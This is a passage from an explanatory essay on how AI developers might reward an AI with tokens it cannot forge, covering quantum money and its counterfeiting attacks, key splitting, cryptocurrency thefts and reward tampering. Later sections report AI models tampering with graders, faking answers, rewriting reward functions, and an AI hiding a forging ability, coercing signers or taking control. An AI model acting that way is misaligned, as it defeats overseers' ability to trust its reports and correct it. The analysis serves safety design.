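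### A tag that no computer can work out

In the simplest version, everyone knows a prime number p, and only remainders after division by p count. The shared secrets are two random numbers, a and b. The tag on a message m, itself written as a number below p, is

a × m + b.

Suppose p is 11, a is 4 and b is 7, and message 3 means "one token for copy 3". The tag is the remainder when 4 × 3 + 7 = 19 is divided by 11, which is 8. The AI sees message 3 with its tag and wants to forge message 5. It knows that 3a + b = 8 modulo 11, but 11 pairs of numbers fit that equation, one for each possible a, and all are equally likely. Since b = 8 − 3a, the tag on message 5 must be 5a + b = 2a + 8. As a runs from 0 to 10, this gives 8, 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4 and 6, so every possible tag appears exactly once. Even an AI with little computing power can draw up this list, and more power would not help it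 narrow the list down. A guess is right with probability 1/11. If p is close to 2¹²⁸, the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

The office can use each pair of secrets only once. If it also tagged message 6 with the same pair, the AI would learn that 6a + b = 9. Subtracting the first equation gives 3a = 1, so a is 4 (because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1) and b is 7. Wegman and Carter found that the office can safely reuse a if it uses a new b for every message. For 10,000 tokens it then needs 10,001 secret numbers, or about 160 kilobytes.

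The verifier must also keep the numbers secret from the AI, since anyone who can check a tag can make one. A private list of random numbers is equally strong and has the same drawback. Unlike the list, a tag also protects a message, so a token can include who earned it and why.

### Why a public check always leaves a way in

No scheme can both let the AI check its own reward and withstand unlimited computation. If the token is a number, the AI can try every number of the right length until one passes, as the genuine one must. Quantum states can't be listed this way, because even one qubit has infinitely many, but *On the (Im)plausibility of Public-Key Quantum Money from Collision-Resistant Hash Functions* (Ananth, Hu and Yuen, 2023) describes a search that still works. The forger prepares n qubits completely at random, runs the public test, and keeps a state that passes. Preparing a completely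 random state is equivalent to picking evenly among 2ⁿ distinct states, one of which can be the genuine token, so a try succeeds at least about once in 2ⁿ times. Because a test can damage the state it examines, the paper's version estimates the chance of acceptance in a way that hardly disturbs the state.

In *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, Aaronson and Christiano (2012) conclude that publicly verifiable quantum money always needs a computational assumption as well as the laws of physics. Searching for a 256-qubit token might take 2²⁵⁶ tries, which is infeasible in practice, but as with hash functions, this difficulty protects the office only if there is no faster method.

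### Wiesner's quantum money

If the office checks the tokens, physics alone can stop duplicates. The physicist Stephen Wiesner had this idea around 1970 but didn't publish it until 1983. His tokens use qubits in four states, written 0, 1, + and −. The states + and − are both equal blends of 0 and 1 that differ in how the two parts combine. A single particle of light can carry such a qubit, with vertical and horizontal polarisation as 0 and 1 and the two diagonals as + and −.

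A measurement can distinguish 0 from 1, or + from −, but not both at once. These two kinds of measurement are called bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis that matches its state gives the right result and leaves the state unchanged. Measuring a 0 in the other basis gives + or − with equal probability and leaves the qubit in that new state, with no trace of the old one.

The scheme works as follows:

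1. For each token, the office picks n states at random from the four and prepares a qubit in each.
2. It records the states in a private table under a serial number, then gives the AI the qubits and the serial number.
3. When the AI hands the token in, the office looks up the serial number and measures each qubit in the recorded basis.
4. It accepts the token if every result matches the table.

The AI can't read the token, because it doesn't know which basis to use for each qubit. It also can't copy the qubits without reading them, because of the no-cloning theorem, which physicists proved in 1982. A machine that copied 0 and 1 correctly would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's effect on a blend is the same blend of its effects on the parts. It would therefore turn + into an equal blend of 00 and 11, but two real copies of + would be an equal blend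 of 00, 01, 10 and 11. If someone measures both qubits to distinguish 0 from 1, the machine's two qubits always match, whereas two real copies match only half the time.

The theorem rules out perfect copying, but a forger might accept copies that usually pass. The obvious method is to measure each qubit in the 0/1 basis and prepare two new qubits in whichever state comes up. Half the time, the original qubit was prepared in that basis and both copies pass. Otherwise each copy passes with probability 1/2, so both pass with probability 1/4. Overall, both copies of a qubit pass with probability 5/8.

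Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012), in *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money*, found the best possible counterfeiting method. With it, a forger who has one n-qubit token can produce two that both pass with probability exactly (3/4)ⁿ. That is 5.6% for 10 qubits, about 3 in 10¹³ for 100, and about 1 in 10³² for 256. A faster computer or a cleverer algorithm cannot improve these odds, because the proof covers every operation that quantum mechanics allows.

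A forger can also start with no token. Molina and colleagues describe a forger who submits, in place of each qubit, half of an entangled pair (two qubits that give linked results when measured). A fake token of n qubits passes with probability 1/2ⁿ, and if it does, the office's measurements turn the halves the forger kept into a second valid token. For 256 qubits, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁷⁷ per attempt.

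In Wiesner's scheme, the bank must keep a large table. In 1982 he and three colleagues suggested computing the states from the serial number with a pseudorandom function, so that the bank needed only one short key. This brings back a hardness assumption, as must any design in which the bank stores only a short secret. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), lecture notes from a course by Scott Aaronson, shows how a forger with unlimited computation can defeat any such bank. The forger starts with every possible secret as a candidate and submits a token made from one of them at random. If the bank usually rejects such tokens, the forger uses some genuine tokens to rule out a fixed fraction of the candidates. For a secret of n bits, this takes a number of attempts proportional to n.

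The reward office can keep the table. Recording which of four states each qubit is in takes two bits, so a table for 10,000 tokens of 256 qubits each takes up 640 kilobytes.

Copies of the AI can share a number from a private list, but only one copy can hold a given Wiesner token. This would matter for an AI that, like Bostrom's, values having tokens rather than exchanging them. But the AI couldn't tell a genuine token from a box of random qubits without asking the office.

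### What happens if the office hands tokens back?

The bound of (3/4)ⁿ assumes that the forger can't practise on the verifier. If the office returns every token after checking it, including those it rejects, Wiesner's scheme fails completely. Aaronson and Andrew Lutomirski independently found the attack. The forger replaces the first qubit of a genuine token with a 0 before submitting it, repeats this 20 times, then does the same with 1, + and −. The office always accepts the right state, never accepts its opposite, and accepts the other two half the time, so a state from the wrong basis has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 checks. The remaining qubits are unchanged because the office measures them in their own bases, so the forger can repeat the process on each of them. Reading a 256-qubit token this way takes about 20,000 checks, after which the forger can make unlimited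 copies.

An office might try to stop this by destroying any token that fails. Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues (2014), in *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money*, showed that this isn't enough if the office still returns the tokens that pass. Their attack uses a spare qubit, the probe, which starts as 0. To test whether a token's first qubit is +, the forger repeats three steps:

1. Turn the probe a very small way from 0 towards 1.
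2. Link the two qubits with an operation that swaps 0 and 1 in the token's qubit if the probe is 1, and does nothing if the probe is 0.
3. Submit the token and get it back.

Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't change +, so if the token's qubit is +, the probe turns steadily until it reaches 1. If the token's qubit is 0 or 1, the office's measurement nearly always returns both qubits to their starting states, so the probe makes no progress toward 1. If the token's qubit is −, the probe swings back and forth and ends at 0. Measuring the probe at the end shows whether the token's qubit was +, and similar tests identify the other states.

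The risk of failing a check is roughly the square of the angle turned, so halving the angle doubles the number of checks but halves the total risk. With 100,000 steps per test, a forger could read a 256-qubit token with less than a 1% chance of ever failing a check. This would take about 45 million checks, and an office that saw the same token that often should become suspicious.

Real qubits pick up errors, so the office has to tolerate some wrong results. If it repairs faulty qubits and returns the token, a forger can keep the original first qubit, send a 0 in its place, and end up with a repaired token and a spare copy of that qubit. Nagaj and colleagues recommend that the bank never return a checked token, but destroy it and issue a new one with a new serial number. This suits reward tokens well, since the AI hands each one in only once.

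Aaronson and Christiano also designed a token that needs no hardness assumption. Only the issuer can verify it, but it stays secure through unlimited checks, even if the issuer returns it each time. Its qubits are heavily entangled, so a forger can't learn them one at a time, but the entanglement also makes the token much harder to build than Wiesner's.

### Quantum tokens that anyone can check

The same design can be made public. The four strings 0000, 1010, 0111 and 1101 form a subspace, because adding any two of them digit by digit, without carrying, gives another string on the list. The token is an equal blend of these four strings. A companion list, 0000, 0101, 1110 and 1011, contains every four-digit string that has 1s in the same positions as each string on the first list an even number of times. A standard operation on every qubit, which exchanges the roles of the two bases, turns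 the token into an equal blend of the strings on the companion list.

The verifier checks that the token contains only strings from the first list, applies the operation, checks the result against the companion list, and reverses the operation to restore the token. A forger who measures the token gets a single string, such as 1010. That string passes the first check but has only a one in four chance of passing the second. For a 512-qubit token, each list would have 2²⁵⁶ strings and the chance would be 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

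To let everyone run these checks, the office has to publish a way to recognise strings on each list without revealing the lists. Aaronson and Christiano proved that if a forger can use the recognisers but not look inside them, the number of uses needed to duplicate an n-qubit token grows roughly as 2^(n/4), or 2¹²⁸ for 512 qubits. This holds even if the forger has unlimited computation between uses. But the office would have to publish the recognisers as a program, which a forger can examine.

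Each token also carries a serial number digitally signed by the office. The signature stops counterfeiters from inventing new serial numbers, and the quantum state stops them from duplicating a token under an old one. Aaronson and Christiano proved that a successful counterfeiter must either forge a signature or copy a quantum state.

The computer scientist Mark Zhandry proposed a stronger kind of token, "quantum lightning", which even its issuer can't duplicate. The issuer starts with an equal blend of all inputs to a hash function, computes the hash, and measures the result, which is random and becomes the serial number. The qubits are left in a blend of all the inputs that hash to that number. Anyone who made two tokens with the same serial number could measure both and would probably find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Such a token would make the threat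 in Bostrom's scheme more credible, because if the office destroyed one, the AI would know that nobody could replace it.

The difficulty is telling a blend of inputs from a single input, which a forger could easily supply. Ordinary hash functions seem to provide no way to do this, so Zhandry used systems of quadratic equations with extra structure, and attackers exploited it. Other public schemes have fared similarly:

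| Scheme | What protects it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser states (2009) | No well-studied problem | Broken about a year later |
| Knots (2012) | Hardness of manipulating blends of knot diagrams | Unbroken in 2016, but very hard to analyse |
| Hidden subspaces, disguised with polynomials (2012) | Hardness of finding the subspace from the polynomials | Broken by attacks published in 2015 and 2022 |
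| Hidden subspaces, disguised by obfuscation (2017) | Obfuscation that resists quantum computers | Depends on whether such obfuscation exists |
| Quantum lightning from quadratic equations (2017) | Hardness of finding many inputs with the same output | Broken in 2021 and 2022 |
| Lattice-based money (2022) | Hardness of lattice problems | Broken within a year |

The obfuscation in the fourth row scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. Ananth and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the known methods either can be broken by quantum computers or rely on new assumptions that researchers had already attacked. Some of the later candidates use lattices, so AI results on lattices are relevant to them too.

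They also proved that a forger can always duplicate public quantum money built from a hash function, without breaking the hash function, if the scheme treats the function as a sealed box and the verifier uses it only on ordinary strings rather than superpositions of them. Other constructions may still be possible. A one-way function is enough to build a digital signature, but nobody has shown that it is enough to build a publicly checkable quantum token. The office would therefore be accepting a more doubtful assumption to stop copies of the AI from sharing tokens.

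### Tokens that nobody has to store

All these tokens last only as long as their qubits. Hull and colleagues wrote in 2020 that existing quantum memories could hold a state for no more than a fraction of a second. Some laboratory systems do much better. In 2021 a team at Tsinghua University estimated that a single trapped ion could keep its state for more than an hour, and another Chinese team recovered a pulse of light from a crystal after an hour, though the pulse was far brighter than a single photon. A useful token would need hundreds of qubits to all last that long. Error correction should eventually extend storage much further, but in 2024 the error-corrected qubit on Google's Willow chip lasted only about 0.3 milliseconds.

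The AI can avoid storing qubits if it measures the token on arrival and keeps the results. *Quantum Money with Classical Verification* (Gavinsky, 2011) describes a token that its holder can redeem by exchanging ordinary messages with the bank. Molina and colleagues analysed a simpler version based on Wiesner's states. The bank names a random basis for each qubit, the holder measures the qubits in those bases and reports the results, and the bank checks the qubits for which it named the right basis. This version still requires storage, because the holder has to keep the qubits until the bank names the bases. A forger with one n-qubit token can pass two of these tests with probability about 0.927ⁿ, so the token needs about 970 qubits to match the protection that 256 give when the bank measures them itself.

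Gavinsky, Gilboa and colleagues (2025) removed that need in *Anonymous Quantum Tokens with Classical Verification*. In their scheme, the bank gives everyone identical quantum states, and each holder can measure a token immediately, without instructions. The token can be pictured as a blend of all the rows in a secret table, with a measurement picking one row at random. The holder later sends the result to the bank, which checks it and records it as spent. The team proved that someone with j tokens has only a small chance of passing the check more than j times, whatever their computing power.

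Because the tokens start out identical, the bank can't tell which holder is redeeming one. Holders can check that two tokens are identical with a swap test, which always passes if they are and fails half the time if they are completely different, so a bank that secretly marked its tokens would risk being caught.

The office would gain little from this unless its AI objected to being tracked. Once measured, the token is a string of ordinary bits that copies of the AI can share, so the office again depends on a list of spent tokens. Gavinsky and colleagues also describe a scheme without quantum states that prevents forgery equally well but doesn't provide anonymity.

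### Tokens that rely on the speed of light

Checking a list of spent tokens takes time. If copies of the AI in London and Tokyo, about 9,600 kilometres apart, present the same number at the same moment, the office's two branches need at least 32 milliseconds to compare records, because no signal travels faster than light. The physicist Adrian Kent has proposed "S-money", which uses this limit to guard against forgery. The holder commits in advance to where the token will be valid, without revealing the place to the issuer, and can't change it later.

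A simple commitment of this kind uses the same formula as Wegman and Carter's tag. The two copies agree beforehand on a secret random number s. The London branch gives the London copy a random number a, and the copy must immediately answer with a × m + s, where m is 0 for London and 1 for Tokyo. At the same moment, the Tokyo copy must give s to the Tokyo branch. The branches can later combine their records and work out m. To still be able to choose either city when it gives s, the Tokyo copy would need two values of s that fit the London answer. Those values differ by exactly a, and news of a can't reach Tokyo in time. If p is large, the copies have a negligible chance of cheating successfully, however much computing power they have.

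The commitment lasts only until a signal could have travelled between the cities, but the participants can extend it with further exchanges. In 2016 researchers kept one going for 24 hours. The office has to trust its own clocks and know where its branches are, but it doesn't need to know where the AI is.

Kent and Damián Pitalúa-García later combined this approach with Wiesner's states. In a basic version, the AI measures every qubit as it arrives, using the 0/1 basis if it wants to spend the token in London and the +/− basis if it prefers Tokyo. Each branch checks only the qubits that the office prepared in that city's basis. To satisfy both branches, a forger would need answers for both bases. Its best chance of success is about 85% per qubit, or roughly 2 in 10¹⁸ for 256 qubits. Each branch can therefore accept a token without waiting for the other. Kent and colleagues have since demonstrated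 such tokens over about 60 kilometres of optical fibre. Like a spent-token list, the method prevents two copies of the AI from both redeeming one token, but not from sharing the measured data.

### Proofs that AI helped to find

AI systems have also strengthened this kind of protection. Unclonable encryption turns a message into a quantum state that two people can't both read later. An attacker receives the encrypted state without the key and divides it between two partners, who can't communicate afterwards. Both partners then learn the key and try to recover the message. If the message is a single bit, they can succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess, so the aim is to stop them from doing noticeably better than that.

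Researchers had sought a single-bit scheme for years. In March, *The uncloneable bit exists* (2026) proved that one was possible without a hardness assumption. In July, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai's *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026) gave a practical version with a nearly optimal bound. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with finding the construction and the proof, which they checked themselves. They also published a Lean version of the main security proof.

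In their scheme, the key tells the reader to measure each qubit in one of three bases or to ignore it. The sender prepares the qubits so that the results, taken together, contain an even number of 1s if the message is 0 and an odd number if it is 1. With n qubits, both partners succeed with probability at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

For 20 qubits this is about 50.05%, and for 200 it exceeds one half by only about 1 in 2¹⁰¹.

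With K possible keys, the general bound is 1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ/K), which falls as K grows. An earlier scheme used only Wiesner's two bases, so it had 2ⁿ keys and the formula gives a useless bound of 1. Two partners can defeat that scheme about 85% of the time, however many qubits it uses. Allowing a third basis and ignored qubits raises the number of keys to 4ⁿ − 1.

In *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) showed in August that Wiesner's two bases are enough for unclonable encryption if the sender also hides the bit with a random mask. They gave GPT the recent papers and asked for a proof, which it produced. When they asked for a different proof using a method they suggested, it found that too. The original idea in a related paper, *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026), was human, but the researchers developed some of its results in long discussions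 with AI models.

Unclonable encryption is of limited use to the office. If the office encrypted a reward message with it, only one of two isolated copies of the AI could reliably read the message. But if the copies can communicate after the key arrives, one can decrypt the message and send it to the other.

### Wrong physics, imperfect devices and dishonest issuers

The quantum bounds hold only if quantum mechanics is correct. The no-cloning argument depends on linearity, and some hypothetical non-linear theories would let a forger distinguish states that are indistinguishable under quantum mechanics. Experiments have found no sign of such non-linearity. A superhuman physicist might discover an exception to quantum mechanics that people have missed, but it couldn't create one. Wegman and Carter's tags don't depend on no-cloning, though they need numbers that the AI can't predict.

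Faulty equipment is a more immediate danger. Bozzio and colleagues warn that forgers can exploit lost particles, measurement errors and sources that emit more than one particle at a time. Many experiments use weak laser pulses instead of single particles. If a pulse contains 0.1 particles on average, about 5% of non-empty pulses contain two or more. A forger can keep one particle from each of those and pass on the rest, and so get perfect copies of some qubits without cloning them.

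The office's tolerance for errors also matters. A forger can make two copies that each have about 85% of their qubits right, and an office that accepted tokens with 15% errors would accept both.

A dishonest equipment supplier could defeat the scheme without breaking any physical law. *Semi-Device Independent Quantum Money* (2018) describes attacks in which the maker of the tokens cooperates with the counterfeiter. For example, a minting machine could hide a description of the states in extra particles that travel with the token. The tokens would still pass every test, but the AI could read the hidden description and make duplicates. An office that let its AI design the minting machine would be taking this risk. The paper rules out money that needs no trust in any device, but offers a scheme that needs less trust than Wiesner's.

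Quantum physics doesn't restrain the issuer either, because anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. Sano (2022), in *Quantum Money Generated by Multiple Untrustworthy Banks*, points out that a bank could duplicate a customer's token to make the original worthless, or issue more tokens than it promised. An employee who could read the office's table, or an AI that stole it, could do the same. Sano proposes making each token from pieces issued by several banks, so that nobody can duplicate it without every bank's help. The holder has to be able to check each piece, so the pieces are publicly verifiable quantum money, and the scheme again needs a hardness assumption.

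## How could an AI obtain the reward without forging it?

An AI that steals the office's table of quantum states can duplicate tokens without breaking any law of physics. Every capability-invariant protection depends on premises that no theorem can guarantee, such as the secrecy of that table. The office's keys have to stay secret, its software has to work as designed, and its verifier has to be intact. The people who issue tokens have to act freely and understand what they are approving, and the AI has to want genuine tokens.

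When one of these premises fails, the security proof can still be correct. A token that the AI signs with a stolen key is a forgery, but the proof covers only forgers who don't have the key. If the AI tricks an employee into signing, the token isn't a forgery. An AI that tampers with the verifier may obtain the reward without any token.

### Stolen keys

The usual defence against key theft is to keep the key in a separate device that signs messages but has no command for releasing the key. This stops an AI that controls only the office's ordinary computers. An AI with better equipment might open the device, or infer the key from the device's timing or power use, so the protection depends on the AI's ability.

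The office can also split the key. In t-of-n signing, n people hold shares of a key, and any t of them can sign together, but fewer can't. Adi Shamir published a way to make such shares in 1979. It uses the same kind of formula as Wegman and Carter's tags. If any two of three people should be able to sign, the office picks a random number r and gives person number x the share

s + r × x,

where s is the key and only remainders after division by a prime count. Suppose the prime is 11, the key is 7 and r is 4. The three shares are then 0, 4 and 8. The first and third people can see that their shares differ by 8 over two steps, so r is 4 and the key is 0 − 4, which is 7 modulo 11. A thief with only the second share knows that s + 2r = 4, which fits every possible key equally well. More computing power wouldn't help, so this part of the protection is capability-invariant and needs no hardness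 assumption.

If the shares were combined into the key for signing, a thief could steal the key. Signing protocols therefore have each person compute part of the signature from their own share. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites FROST, a protocol that takes two rounds of messages, and later work on refreshing the shares. In the example, adding 5x to each share refreshes them to 5, 3 and 1, which still encode the key 7. An AI that stole one share before the refresh and a different one afterwards would learn nothing about the key. FROST relies on elliptic curves, but a scheme that needs any three of five employees to sign can use hash functions instead.

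Splitting the key helps most when the shares are hard to steal for different reasons. If the AI has an independent 5% chance of stealing each of the five shares, its chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%. But if all five people use the same signing software, and the AI has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it that exposes every share, the AI is more than eight times as likely to get the shares through that flaw as through separate thefts.

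Blockworks reports that the security company Fireblocks found such flaws in two widely used protocols for splitting keys. The flaws reduced the protocols' protection to that of a single key. Fireblocks identified 16 affected wallet providers and open-source libraries.

### Faulty software

Before it attacked HAWK and AES, Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use to protect data. Anthropic says the vulnerabilities came from programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms, not from weaknesses in the mathematics.

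A programming mistake can make a token far easier to guess than its length suggests. Suppose an error leaves the office's generator of 256-bit numbers with only 2³² possible starting states. If the office publishes hashes of the numbers, an AI making a billion guesses a second could test every state in about four seconds. A similar error in the Debian version of Linux left only about 33,000 possible keys of each type and size for almost two years, until 2008.

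Formal verification can rule out many such mistakes. Programmers write a precise specification and prove, with a computer checking each step, that the program meets it on every input. If the specification requires the verifier to accept only messages with valid signatures, even a superhuman attacker can't find an input that makes the program accept anything else. This guarantee is capability-invariant, but it covers only what is in the specification. That may leave out the program's running time, which can reveal secrets, or what happens when two copies of the AI submit the same token at once. The guarantee also depends on the chip carrying out instructions correctly and on nobody replacing the program after verification.

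The weak point therefore moves from a large body of code to a shorter specification and the hardware underneath. This is progress, because people can check a short specification much more thoroughly. Carlsmith lists formal verification among the ways to harden an AI's surroundings, but expects that hardening them against a superintelligence would require superhuman work. An office that gave this work to its own AI would risk the AI leaving a gap it could exploit later.

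### Signers who approve the wrong thing

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to the North Korean government. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the wallet required approval from at least three people. The attackers had altered the website where these people reviewed the request, so they all saw what looked like a routine internal transfer and approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

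The cryptography worked as designed, and every signature was valid. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers had hardware devices to protect their keys but approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices. Checking might not have been easy. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes how some wallets ask people to sign data they can't interpret.

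Requiring several signatures didn't help, because all the signers relied on the same display. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults the lack of independent checks on what a transaction would do. An office that requires signatures from three of five employees would have the same weakness if one program prepared the message "Token 4,817, for copy 12" and showed it to all of them.

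A larger theft in October 2026 raised a similar problem. Binance, another exchange, lost about $6.3 billion after an attacker reached a system that could submit withdrawals. Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that any private key had leaked, and quotes an analyst who saw no evidence that AI had played a role. But in *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026), the former head of another exchange says the attackers probably got keys for at least two wallets. Both reports are early. If Binance is right, better hardware for storing keys would not have prevented the theft, because a protected key can still be used to sign anything an authorised system submits.

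Syed and colleagues propose sending the customer's instruction directly to independent checkers, who decode the exact data awaiting signature and compare it with the instruction. In the office, the reviewer's decision would go separately to each signer's own machine. Another system would enforce a spending limit to cap the damage if the instruction itself was false. A prototype, which handled artificial records rather than real transactions, rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. When the researchers compromised the source of the instructions, bad requests got through, but the limit still capped spending.

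These checks are capability-relative, because they work only if the AI cannot compromise enough of the separate systems. The office could limit its losses to one token a day, but this would do little to restrain Bostrom's AI, which gets 99% of its maximum utility from the first token.

### Persuading or threatening the issuer

An AI that can persuade the people reading a display doesn't need to alter it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. All the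 human persuaders except randomly chosen online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a tournament of online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
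| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

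Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But to get today's token, an AI needs to keep the office persuaded only until the office signs.

The study doesn't show how easily an AI could sway a trained reviewer. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, they had no rule to apply, and they risked at most £1. A reviewer who has a checklist and knows the AI is seeking a reward should be harder to persuade. The office could also limit the length and speed of the AI's messages, or have someone who never talks to the AI check the reviewer's work. All these measures are capability-relative. The experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests that such limits would help against the models tested, but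 a better persuader might need fewer words.

An AI that failed to persuade employees to sign might succeed by threatening them. A signature made under blackmail is as valid as any other. With three-of-five signing, the AI would have to coerce at least three people, which is harder if they live in different places and work for different organisations. Requiring all five signatures would make coercion harder still, but then one absent employee could stop the AI from being rewarded.

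### Tampering with the verifier

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an AI could interfere with the process that rewards it. In *reward function tampering*, the AI changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In *RF-input tampering*, it corrupts the information that the program receives. Both can raise the observed reward, which the AI receives, without raising the intended reward, which would encourage the task people wanted done.

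In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid earns a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can push a real diamond there, or it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The reward program then works correctly but counts the pictures as diamonds. At the research company, an AI would tamper with the reward function if it made the verifier accept every message. If it instead falsified the experimental results in its daily report, it would tamper with the input to the office's review, and the office would give it a genuine token.

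Current AI systems sometimes try to interfere with their graders. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Some models tampered with the grading system, but this never raised a score because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to guess the secret seeds of a program that generated hidden tests, as a forger might try to guess the office's secret numbers. Only eight attempts of any kind earned anything, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

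Keeping a clean copy of the verifier on a separate machine would protect the office in the same way. This protection is capability-relative, since it lasts only until an AI can reach that machine. The AI could also obtain the reward without touching the verifier. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in about one run in eight, two Claude models reached their answers without doing the work, and a GPT model did so in half of its runs. In most of these cases, the model gave a value that matched the correct answer but didn't appear in anything it had run or read.

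*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally became more common with successive releases, up to the models just before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But the rates also depended on how many opportunities to cheat each task offered, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are more inclined to cheat in every setting.

Rewriting the reward program itself has been rare, even in an experiment designed to encourage it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to, though less than 1% of the time. Further training to discourage such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review cautions that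 the training was artificial and might not resemble ordinary development.

### Does the AI want the token or the word "accept"?

As long as the verifier works, an AI that values genuine tokens can behave exactly like one that values the verifier's "accept" signal, because each gets what it values only when a genuine token arrives. The difference shows when the AI can tamper with the verifier. Suppose it could make the verifier accept blank messages a thousand times a day. An AI that values acceptances would gain a thousand a day, but one that values tokens would gain nothing, because it would have no new tokens.

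A strong signature scheme makes valid tokens hard to forge, but the "accept" signal may be a single bit in a computer's memory. Anyone who can write to that memory can change the bit without the signing key, so a longer key wouldn't make this harder. A cryptographic proof also can't establish whether an AI values the valid token or the "accept" signal, because the proof only covers which messages pass a check, and the AI's values depend on how its developers built and trained it.

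Everitt and colleagues propose designs that remove the incentive to tamper. In one, the AI judges its plans by its present reward function, even if a plan would change that function. An AI that is currently rewarded for genuine tokens would see no benefit in switching to a function that rewards blank messages. In another, the reward depends on what the AI believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An AI that taped a picture to its camera would know it was a picture and get no reward.

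They argue that these designs remain effective however capable the AI becomes. But the second design works only if the reward program can interpret the AI's beliefs correctly. They also set aside the possibility that training produces an AI with goals other than those its designers specified. This is the main obstacle, because developers can't yet reliably choose what an AI will value.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that they have succeeded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small text-based worlds, where they often earned a high observed reward while failing a hidden safety objective. In one world, models appeared to behave safely only because they had misunderstood the environment. Similarly, an AI might leave the verifier alone because it wants genuine tokens, or because it hasn't noticed that it could tamper.

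The office could learn more by offering the AI a choice between one genuine token and a verifier set to accept anything. Carlsmith suggests that making credible offers to AIs can reveal what they want. But an AI that suspected it was being tested might choose the token just to look trustworthy.

### Taking control of the office

A sufficiently powerful AI might take over instead of using any of these methods, since, as Carlsmith accepts, it could get more of any reward that way. If it controlled the office, it could issue itself as many genuine tokens as it wanted, whether the office used ordinary signatures, information-theoretic tags or quantum money.

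Carlsmith therefore treats rewards as one safeguard among several. Developers would also have to limit the AI's tools and information, monitor its actions, secure the computers around it and try to give it safe motivations. Monitoring has to be extensive to be useful. He considers an AI that needs only five bad actions to escape while people check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. Even if they check every action, the AI may finish before they can respond.

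These safeguards don't have to be perfect to strengthen the incentive to cooperate. If the AI can't forge tokens, it can only get them dishonestly by stealing a key, deceiving somebody or attempting a takeover, and each of these might fail. Anything that makes failure more likely makes earning tokens honestly more attractive. But both the restrictions and the rewards become less effective as the AI becomes more powerful. Carlsmith thinks that by the time developers build full superintelligence, they will probably need a mature science of controlling what AIs want.

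## What happens if a protection fails and nobody notices?

An AI that learned to forge its reward would have good reason to hide the ability. If the office found out, it would change the tokens, and the AI would lose what it had gained. So the AI might go on doing good work and collecting its usual rewards, even though the threat of losing them no longer restrained it. It would look the same to the office as an AI that couldn't forge anything.

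### Attacks that stayed secret

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, or DES. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Many ciphers mix in the key by flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. Both messages get the same flips, so the difference between them doesn't change, and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. Other steps replace one small group of bits with another, and some differences come out of those steps more often than others, which lets the attacker work out parts of the key.

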